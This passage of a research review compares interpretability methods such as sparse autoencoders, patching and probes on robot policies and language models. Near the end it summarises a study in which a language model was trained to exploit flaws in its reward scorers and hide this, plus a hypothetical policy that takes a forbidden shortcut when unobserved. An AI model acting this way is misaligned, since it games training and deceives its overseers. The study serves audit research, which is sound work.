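where $D_g$ holds the block's $b$ directions. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block can show which value it has. An SAE might need separate features for the gripper being on the left, in the middle and on the right, while a single block can represent the gripper's position.

The researchers compared three-dimensional blocks with SAEs trained on the same 52 million unaveraged activations from MolmoAct2, another VLA model. They told the policy to pick up one of two objects, searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect it to the other, and then tested that set on new scenes. Recovery compares the set's effect with the effect of swapping in activations recorded when the policy was targeting the other object.

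| Where they edited | Blocks needed | Recovery | SAE features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Final token before the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Each block contains three numbers, so 20 blocks involve more numbers than 36 SAE features, even though there are fewer blocks. On image patches, the SAE also transferred better to new scenes. In live runs that edited only the word for the object, blocks redirected the robot in all 60 trials, and it completed the task in 93%. The SAE redirected it in 88%, and it completed the task in 75%. The gap between the methods is too large to be chance variation between trials, but it comes from only three pairs of objects.

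The search shows that a feature's effect on the robot carries over to new scenes, which is useful for control. But it selected features by their effects, not their names, so it doesn't test whether someone could have predicted an effect from a name.

Another experiment in the same work comes closer to testing a name. One block in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 without learning from the moments in the demonstrations when this block was strongly active, which removed 1.4% of the training signal. If the block marks recovery, the new policy should be worse at it. After someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3 seconds when they removed random moments. The text instead gives 14.3 seconds for the new policy and 1.9 seconds for ordinary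 fine-tuning, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The new policy still completed normal tasks. This supports the name as a description of the data, but it doesn't show that the policy uses that block to recover.

### From names to explanations of failure

MIND is meant to explain failures, and explaining them depends more on the features' names than detecting them does. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that reads the named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that reads the full activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. But the first monitor uses only the features' activity, so it would work equally well if the names were wrong.

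A language model explains a failure by writing a short diagnosis from a record of which named concepts were active. Ahmed and colleagues compared the failure category in each diagnosis with the simulator's. The language model was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record was right for 16. For π0.5, the language model was right for 33% of detected failures and the rule for 36%. In the OpenVLA tests, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers matched the record, so most of the errors must come from the record itself.

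Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts, because their list doesn't cover the phases that separate one kind of failure from another. Low recall may contribute too. MIND assumes that the policy did not represent a concept if the features named for it never fire, but a feature can be given a name with a recall of 0.05, which means it fires in only 5% of the cases where the concept is present. On the physical robot, a linear probe could also read every concept from the activations, including those for which the SAE had no named feature.

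Checking feature names against the simulator also doesn't distinguish a wrong name from a mistake by the policy. Suppose the "bowl grasped" feature fires while the gripper is empty. Either the name is wrong for that frame, or the name is right and the policy has wrongly registered a grasp. The naming rule counts both as errors, even though a diagnosis should reveal the second. Switching the feature off at that moment would help to tell them apart. If the arm then stops moving toward the plate and tries the grasp again, the rest of the network was probably using the feature as a signal that the bowl was in hand.

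## Does a robot policy follow the object or a remembered place?

If the bowl is in the same place in every recording, a feature named "gripper near the bowl" can pass every check against the simulator even if it only tracks whether the gripper is near that spot on the table. Saliency maps and probes have the same problem, because the bowl and that spot occupy the same pixels.

LIBERO's robot training data includes 50 demonstrations per task. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out that the layout hardly changes between them, so training doesn't require a policy to learn to identify an object independently of its location. The standard test uses nearly the same layouts.

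Moving the bowl distinguishes the two explanations, because a policy that reads the bowl's position from the image would reach for its new location, while one that relies on a remembered place would reach for the old one. Removing the bowl only partly separates them. If the arm stops reaching, the policy may have been reading the bowl's position from the image, or it may have been using the bowl only to recognize the task before reaching for a remembered spot.

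### Moving the target

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of LIBERO that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, one at a time. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists average success rates for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, of 92.3% on the original tasks, 90.5% when the objects looked different and 0.0% when they had moved.

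Newer policies do better, but most still fail far more often than they succeed. The table gives success rates after objects changed places. The figures come from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), which introduces the policy in the last column.

| Suite | X-VLA | π0.5 | Video Prediction Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0% | 20% | 54% |
| Object | 2% | 17% | 58% |
| Goal | 1% | 38% | 37% |
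| LIBERO-10 | 0% | 8% | 20% |

Success rates vary between studies. *HarnessPAI* (2026) measured 29.8% for π0.5 on the Object suite instead of 17%. Its own agent-based control system completed 493 of 500 attempts on the same suite, so the moved objects were within reach. Practice in the old layouts doesn't seem to help. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy failed every attempt at five tasks with swapped objects, both before and after reinforcement learning.

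Success rates don't show where the arm went, but Zhou and colleagues describe rollouts in which the hand went to the original position even after small shifts. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the policy closed the gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. These are examples rather than counts, but they suggest what happens in the Object suite. According to *RHO* (2026), the target in that suite moves to the edge of the scene and a random object takes its old place.

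*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the effects of adding objects and moving the target. Several policies' performance fell little when unfamiliar objects appeared around the target, but much more when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies learned positions instead of what the objects are.

That conclusion may be too strong for some of them. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 still succeeded in 70.4% of attempts over both kinds of change together, down from 94.2%. The target didn't move in some of those attempts, which explains part of the gap between 70.4% and the 0.0% in LIBERO-PRO. Another part may arise because LIBERO-PRO can put a different object exactly where the target used to be, while LIBERO-Plus shifts the target but keeps its important relations to its neighbours.

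Both benchmarks move objects before the attempt begins. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) adds a test that slides the target along the table during the attempt, for example just before the gripper closes. This could distinguish a policy that never locates the object from one that locates it once and then follows a fixed path.

### A policy trained on moved objects

Singh and Kanjilal trained a policy on 132,610 generated demonstrations in which the objects and furniture stood in new places. They also gave it a list of the objects and their positions, estimated from the camera image by a separate vision system. After LIBERO-PRO's position changes, the policy succeeded in 53% of attempts on Spatial, 51% on LIBERO-10 and 94% on Object. No earlier VLA model on the benchmark's leaderboard had exceeded 20% on these suites.

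They then shuffled the positions in the list while leaving the camera images correct. Success on the original Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that replayed a remembered path would have been unaffected, so this one used the positions it received. The experiment doesn't show whether the varied demonstrations or the explicit list mattered more, because the system combines them.

### Moving the instruction instead

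Another way to test whether a policy is repeating a habit is to keep the scene the same and ask for a different object. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested policies with new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the original training task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%.

Removing the training object from the scene raised the share of attempts that reached the named object from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three policies. If the policies had only been reaching for a remembered place, they would have grasped at empty space and touched the named object no more often than before. Seeing the training object must therefore have been part of why the arm moved toward it.

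*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed identical starting scenes with a different target named each time. Ten policies followed every instruction for only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, while choosing at random would have achieved 16%. The policies scored below chance because one that always takes the same object can never follow all the instructions for a scene. A GPT-6 agent with tools reached 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

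This leaves open whether a policy is biased towards a particular object or a particular place. To find out, Li and colleagues ran another test in which they swapped a red and a blue object as well as the instruction. The table shows which object each of three idealised policies would take.

| Scene and instruction | Follows instructions | Always goes left | Always takes red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, "take red" | Red | Red | Red |
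| Red on the left, "take blue" | Blue | Red | Red |
| Red on the right, "take red" | Red | Blue | Red |
| Red on the right, "take blue" | Blue | Blue | Red |

In the first row, all three do the same thing. A benchmark that tested only that combination would give each a perfect score, and a saliency map highlighting the red object would look reasonable for all of them.

### Writing one task into another

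Grant and colleagues, in the study that also compared ways of pooling SAEs, looked for the remembered place inside the network. They extended activation patching to whole rollouts, overwriting the live activations at every step of task B with ones recorded during task A, while the camera still showed B's scene:

$$H^{B}_{t,\ell} \leftarrow H^{A}_{t,\ell}$$

Here $t$ is the time step and $\ell$ is the layer. In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 planned actions. They reasoned that a policy with a general representation of the task would adapt to the new scene, while one that replays coordinates would repeat A's path.

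To score a run, they compared the direction of each injected action $a_t$ with the actions from the two original runs:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means the action is closer to task A's. The main override rate is the share of steps with a positive $\Delta_t$ among those that aren't near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05. A second version includes the near-ties and counts them by sign.

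| Policy | Override, near-ties excluded | Override, near-ties counted | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The π0.5 result covers 1,968 episodes and hardly depends on near-ties, which made up 0.3% of steps. Near-ties made up 60% of X-VLA's steps, so the 99.8% describes only the other 40%. For X-VLA and GR00T, the middle column uses the hand's velocity instead of the commanded action, which makes the two columns hard to compare.

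Without injection, the override rate was between 0 and 6%. Injecting a random direction of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of 50% in 50 episodes and 45.5% in a repeat with 200. The resulting actions resembled neither task, so each task was the closer match in about half the comparisons. A rate near 50% can therefore mean that the injection merely disrupted the policy.

The overall figures for SmolVLA and GR00T are close to 50%, but each averages very different results. Injecting into SmolVLA's action expert gave 78.6%, compared with 25.6% for its vision-language part. GR00T's rate was 85.6% on Goal and 33.3% on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. The method may also contribute because, as in the SAE tests, they could replace only part of each SmolVLA layer's output.

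The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the robot repeats a path. Injecting the recorded steps into π0.5 in random order still produced a rate of 87.0% in one test and 70 to 83% in others. By a stricter measure, which compares the shapes of whole paths, the injected run was closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes on Goal and 86.4% on Spatial, but only 45.8% on LIBERO-10, where injection often cut the run short.

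### Is this memory or playback?

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 contains motor programs tied to places on the table, and that this explains why it fails when objects move. Their injection doesn't establish this, because it overwrites the output of layer 17, the last of the action expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0), at every action position. After that, camera input can't affect the movement.

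The arithmetic makes this plain. The corrections that turn π0.5's starting noise $\varepsilon$ into an action added up to $a^A - \varepsilon_A$ in the recorded run. Injection reproduces the same corrections whatever the scene, so the new action is

$$a = a^A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

If both runs start from the same noise, the result is exactly the recorded action, as Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. Their main simulated runs used fresh noise, so the robot carried out noisy copies of the recorded action. Sending the recorded motor commands straight to the arm, without the network, would have produced much the same behaviour.

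A policy that located every object perfectly would therefore show the same override. Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the Goal demonstrations, and all three versions followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes. The same explanation accounts for this result, so it is weaker support than it might seem. They predict that more varied training would weaken the override, but if the injection is playback, variety should make no difference.

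Even the claim about absolute coordinates needs another test. In simulation, π0.5's actions move the hand relative to its current position, so the same commands would take it to a different place if the arm started elsewhere. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try moving the whole simulated world, which would distinguish absolute positions from positions relative to the scene.

Injecting at an earlier point, as in the maze experiments, leaves more of the computation to the policy. Grant and colleagues did this in π0.5's vision-language part, using the same filler-word test as for X-VLA. They added a single direction at an early layer in place of the missing instruction, and the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction. The live image still guides the movement here, so repeating the test with the target moved would show whether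 the robot goes to the object or to its old location.

### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The policy succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. They then recorded two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected the recording from each task into the other.

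| Condition | Stacking injected, told to move the toy | Toy task injected, told to stack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The numbers are counts of attempts in which the arm did the injected task. In the eight exceptions, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. These runs reused the noise from the recording because fresh noise had weakened the effect on the real arm.

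Next they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations injected, the arm went to the old position in 50 of 50 attempts, as it would if it were playing back the recorded movement. It closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if they had swapped two blocks.

Without injection, the same policy on the same arm went to the moved object when given the instruction for that task. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. The result also shows that the policy doesn't normally depend on the remembered position, at least for this task and distance. The recorded activations contain the movement the policy computed for one scene, but they don't show how it computed that movement. The uninjected runs suggest that it used the camera.

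The LIBERO-PRO failures are still real, and they occurred in unedited policies. The UR10e policy may have been trained on more varied object positions, which would fit Singh and Kanjilal's results. Training one copy of π0.5 on fixed layouts and another on varied layouts, then running both with moved objects, would test this without any injection.

### Readable and used

The study by Grant and colleagues also provides a test of probes. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA model identified the type of instruction the policy had received, such as ordinary, blank or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials when told not to, compared with 86.7% when given the ordinary instruction. That difference is only three trials and could be chance.

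The activations therefore distinguished the negated instruction from ordinary ones, but the policy didn't use that information to refrain from acting. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the policy represents what a prohibition means, since detecting a word like "don't" is enough to recognise a negated instruction. Imitating demonstrations of completed tasks would also do little to teach a policy to refuse.

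π0.5 also uses instructions to some extent. With a blank instruction, its success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal, where ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. On Spatial, where the scene provides more information about the task, it fell from 91.0% to 55.0%. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of attempts on Object with no instruction, and Fei and colleagues also found little change there. How much a policy depends on the same information can vary by scene, and a probe's accuracy doesn't measure that dependence.

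Swapping the information is a more direct test. Grant and colleagues found the 20 of 1,024 coordinates in π0.5's last expert layer that best distinguished four Goal tasks, then replaced only those with values from another task. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Replacing all 1,024 made it fail completely in four of the five pairs. The 20 coordinates identify the task but don't control the movement by themselves, although the policy might carry the same information elsewhere.

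A similar experiment could test a probe for the bowl's position. The experimenter would train the probe on scenes with the bowl in many places, then move the bowl and compare the probe's output with where the hand goes. If the probe gives the new position but the hand goes to the old one, the policy has encoded the move without acting on it. If the hand also goes to the new position, the experimenter would still have to change the encoded position without changing the image and see whether the hand follows.

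## Are physical tasks a better test than text?

The best argument for physical tasks is that the right answer doesn't depend on what a model or annotator thinks. A simulator records that a mug is at a certain spot, and an experimenter can remove the mug and measure how many centimetres the hand's path shifts. Errors can also make tasks fail, as when an SAE with a near-perfect score on stored activations left OpenVLA unable to finish a single task.

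The best argument for text is that it is easier to control. Changing "Paris" to "Tokyo" in a sentence doesn't require an inpainting model or leave a stray shadow, as editing an image can, and it is easy enough to do tens of thousands of times. Anyone can read the output. Researchers can also build small language-style models whose inner workings they know, and none of the robot studies above used a policy whose workings were known in this way.

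### Swapping one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one attribute of a thing and nothing else. Their dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities. A language model reads "Paris is in the continent of" and, in a separate run, a sentence about Tokyo. The experimenter copies only the supposed "continent" feature from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, and the model should now answer "Asia". The same edit should leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" unchanged. Cause is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, Isolation is the share that leave the others alone, and the final score averages them:

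$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

This is activation patching with an added check for side effects. Robot studies seldom include this check, although Jin and colleagues tested their features on a second task.

On Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, an SAE scored 48.6% on entities that the researchers had held back. Overwriting the whole activation scored 40.5%, and the best method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired edits, scored 60.1%. The score averages Cause and Isolation, so an edit that did nothing would score 50%, with no Cause and perfect Isolation. The SAE's score is therefore no evidence that it isolated anything. Part of the shortfall may come from the model, however. Country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude, which suggests that Llama 2 doesn't store them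 separately.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), extend the idea to variables that are steps in a computation. They hypothesise, for example, that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the option at that position. If certain features encode the position, copying them from a question whose answer is third into another question should make the model choose the third option there. The table shows the percentage of swaps after which the model's output matched the prediction, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google.

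| Variable | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Directions trained on labels | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, science questions | 54 | 63 | 76 | 43 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 51 | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| A city's continent | 64 | 66 | 75 | 48 |
| A city's country | 49 | 53 | 57 | 49 |
| Carrying the one in addition | 32 | 33 | 31 | 29 |

The SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates in any row. For both, a mask learned from labels which ones to swap. In the last row, every method performed at about chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may never compute a "carry" at all, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't find. Text has the same problem here as a robot scene, because when nobody knows the mechanism, a search may fail because either the method or the hypothesis is wrong. In a later competition built on this benchmark,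 non-linear ways of splitting up the activations brought substantial improvements, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

Another measurement shows that SAEs are far from having one feature per fact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for a small set of features that would switch a city's country. The search selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in one SAE and 2,828 in another. They also removed single features in many contexts and recorded how the scores of the possible next words changed. The changes rarely lined up along one direction. Features for facts had somewhat organised effects, while those active during copying or rule-following mostly had scattered ones. Similarly, the π0.5 feature that raised a bowl during one robot task did not do so under an unrelated instruction.

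### How SAEs compare with simple baselines

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including RAVEL. SAEs that reconstructed activations better didn't reliably do better on the other measures. The "Matryoshka" design, which learns coarse and fine features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the other designs but separated concepts much better. Simple baselines beat every kind of SAE on several of the tasks.

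To measure how much a reconstruction damages the model, SAEBench compares its errors in predicting the next word:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the layer set to zero. This score has the same form as the recovered success rate suggested earlier for robots, and it can make an SAE look better than it is. If the three losses are 2.5, 3.0 and 12, the score is 0.95, even though the model now gives the correct next word only about 61% of the probability it used to. The score is high because setting a layer to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

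The measures are less reliable than their users assumed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be meaningful. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.083 for one setting of targeted probe perturbation, where the average score was only 0.094. Scores on targeted probe perturbation and on spurious correlation removal could also fall as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, he could distinguish them with confidence on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

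Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE would score if it couldn't learn properly. They fixed its dictionary or its encoder at random values, or let each dictionary direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These handicapped SAEs came close to ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
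| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL score | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gap in probing is smaller than Chanin's threshold. But the "random" dictionaries behind the closest matches still had a good deal of room to learn, because a direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the dictionary completely, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures separate learning from chance poorly, which is a fair conclusion.

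They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common directions and missed the rare ones. If the same happens with policies, a dictionary could easily have a feature for "arm moving" but not for a slipping grasp.

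Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, report that SAEs can produce interpretable features even for a language model with random weights. In contrast, Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule produced no names in an untrained copy of OpenVLA, a robot model. Different tests may explain the different results. In the usual text test, one language model describes a feature from examples and another uses the description to predict when the feature fires, so any regularity that a language model can put into words can pass. Ahmed and colleagues accepted a name only if it matched facts recorded by the simulator. This is an advantage of physical tasks, but nobody has run both tests on both kinds of network.

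SAEs did badly in steering tests at first. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make Gemma 2 work a given concept into its answers, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. Other methods also beat SAEs at detecting concepts. One of the best just subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

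Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute part of this result to the poor feature descriptions in AxBench, which a language model had written. They matched features to people's tags on forum posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still not as well as prompting. Because their method keeps only the 50 best matches for a forum, it shows that an SAE contains some good steering features but doesn't show that it has one for every concept a user might choose.

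A feature can also have an accurate description and still not fire on most of what it describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired. Of 1,347 features with accurate descriptions, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so bad writing wasn't the cause. A simulator makes this check easier because it labels every frame, including those in which the feature doesn't fire.

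### Models with a known answer inside

Text has its clearest advantage where researchers know the mechanism. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where each step of the program is in the network. However, the weights look nothing like those that training produces, an objection that also applies to the hand-set colour network. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a compromise. Its networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the training forces chosen components to play chosen roles and stops the rest from affecting the output.

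Mueller and colleagues trained a network in this style on a standard exercise, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They then tested whether methods for finding circuits, the connections responsible for a behaviour, could recover the ones they had built in. The middle column below shows how well each method ranked the connections, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column gives results for GPT-2, whose true circuit nobody knows. There they kept only the top-ranked connections, tried many cut-offs, and measured how far the reduced network's behaviour was from the full network's.

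| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection measures its effect most directly, and it gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and never intervenes, did the reverse. The two columns come from different networks, and patching is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples for it, so the conflict may have several causes. Mueller and colleagues point out that testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effect, as with the two red lights. Still, a robot study has only the equivalent of the last column, and these results are a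 reason not to treat success there as proof that a method found the mechanism.

Board games provide a known state to check against, rather than a known circuit. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from written lists of moves, without being told the rules or that there was a board. The moves determine the position of every disc, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement, much like the position of a bowl in a simulator. In the chess version, researchers collect features that indicate a piece on a given square with a precision of at least 0.95, then try to rebuild the board from those features in new games. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a best score of 0.85 out of 1, below what linear probes achieve. On a test of whether each of a broader set of board properties has a single matching feature,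 the best dictionaries scored only 0.48.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) reports a score of 0.01 for an SAE on a chess model's first layer, where probes find almost no information about the board. Also counting pieces still on their starting squares raised the score to 0.52. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that only tracks how far the game has gone can predict where they are. LIBERO's fixed layouts can similarly make a feature appear to represent "near the bowl" when it doesn't.

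Some researchers plant an objective instead of a circuit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs alone, because the successful teams had other tools too. The researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, but not how the network did it.

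### Comparing the two settings

Swapping one word in a text can change several properties of what it describes. Replacing Paris with Tokyo changes the country, language, continent and time zone together, which is why RAVEL includes an Isolation score. A simulator can change a mug's position and colour independently. Rendered scenes therefore allow cleaner changes to a single property than text does, but text allows cleaner changes than edited photographs do.

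Swapping words also leaves a natural sentence, whereas covering part of an image with a grey square or inpainting it carelessly leaves an unnatural image. Removing something is harder in text than in a scene. A table looks ordinary without a mug on it, but a sentence usually becomes ungrammatical without its subject, and filling the gap with a blank token gives the model an unfamiliar input, the problem Hase and colleagues described. Text therefore works well for testing which of two things a model has registered, but scenes are better for testing whether a thing matters at all.

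Physical tasks are a better source of independent labels than text, because a simulator's recorded coordinates aren't subject to a language model's errors. Facts about cities and chess positions are just as independent, but they cover a small part of what people want to find in a language model. For open-ended concepts, a language model often writes the examples, names the feature and grades the result, as in AxBench.

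One run of a language model scores every word in its vocabulary, so even a small effect is visible immediately, and a person can read the answer and notice something unexpected. One step of OpenVLA produces only seven numbers, but a whole rollout also shows whether small errors grow. Most of the text tests above score a single word or a stored activation. Language models that write long answers or work as agents can also accumulate errors over many steps, so the lack of closed-loop tests is a limitation of these benchmarks more than of text.

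Text is much cheaper than physical tasks. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, or less than $2.40 for 40,000. The usual LIBERO setup runs 2,000 rollouts. If each takes 100 steps and OpenVLA acts six times a second, one pass takes over nine hours on one graphics card, and testing 100 features separately would take more than five weeks. Researchers can save time by running simulations in parallel, but they pay for the extra hardware.

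The same difference limits what a robot test can detect. The standard error for two batches of 50 rollouts is eight percentage points. It would fall to 0.3 points with two batches of 40,000 sentences, the number Mueller and colleagues generated for the exercise with Mary and John, if the sentences were independent. They aren't quite independent, because they share templates. More sentences also don't remove every kind of noise. In Chanin's audit, retraining the SAEs from another seed changed which variant scored best on several measures. Robot studies that train one SAE per layer have this source of error as well as small batches.

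Whether physical tasks or text provide the better test depends on the claim. If a saliency map implies that a policy relies on the mug, moving the mug tests that more directly than any sentence could. If someone claims to have found the parts of a network that carry out a computation, the answer is known in advance only in compiled or specially trained models, among the settings discussed here. Physical tasks provide better labels for checking whether an SAE feature stands for a certain concept, though the statistics are better with text.

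### Do results carry over?

Results don't always carry over from one model to another, even within one setting. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction results were similar in Gemma 2 and Pythia, a model less than a tenth of its size, but measures based on human concepts showed quite different patterns. They suspect that the smaller model represents those concepts weakly. The differences are larger among VLA models. Averaging over action tokens ruined π0.5's performance but improved X-VLA's, and clamping a "move" feature pushed OpenVLA's arm in the named direction and π0.5's in the opposite direction. Many of these policies also learned from a few dozen tasks with fixed layouts, so their dictionaries may be full of memorised scenes that have no counterpart in a model trained on much of the internet.

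Two findings appear in both text and physical tasks. Reconstruction quality poorly predicts whether an SAE is useful, both in SAEBench and in live rollouts. Where labels exist, directions fitted to them do at least as well as SAE features. Fitted directions outperformed SAE features on RAVEL and in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and one steered OpenVLA's arm about as well as a direction from an SAE. Because the tests and models differ so much, this agreement is more convincing than another result from either setting would be.

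The comparison with raw coordinates points the other way. SAE features were no better than coordinates in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, yet on π0.5 Ahmed and colleagues found valid names for far more concepts with SAE features than with coordinates. Physical tasks may suit SAEs better, but the two tests also measure different things. The benchmark allows a trained mask to combine any number of coordinates, while the π0.5 test requires a single unit that can be validly named. An SAE could easily do worse than coordinates on the first test and better on the second.

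Many people turn to interpretability because of concerns such as deception, which are harder to test with physical tasks. Deception has no shape or position to measure, and an experimenter can't physically remove it. The nearest physical substitute would be a policy trained to have a particular habit, such as taking a forbidden shortcut when a camera is covered. Finding the habit would be a useful test of a method, but the habit would depend on something visible and easy to switch on and off, while a language model's intention to mislead may not. Models trained to have a hidden objective are closer to the problem, even though their ground truth covers only what the trainers intended.

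None of the studies discussed so far has scored the same method in both settings under matching rules. Integrated gradients comes closest, having done well on the rendered birds and, when applied to a network's connections instead of pixels, on the known language circuit. For robots and navigation, though, the evidence is mostly agreement with human labels. A matched comparison looks feasible, since Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OpenVLA contains a version of that same model. Researchers could train SAEs on both models the same way, swap a city's country in Llama 2 and the robot's target object in OpenVLA, and count the side effects in each.
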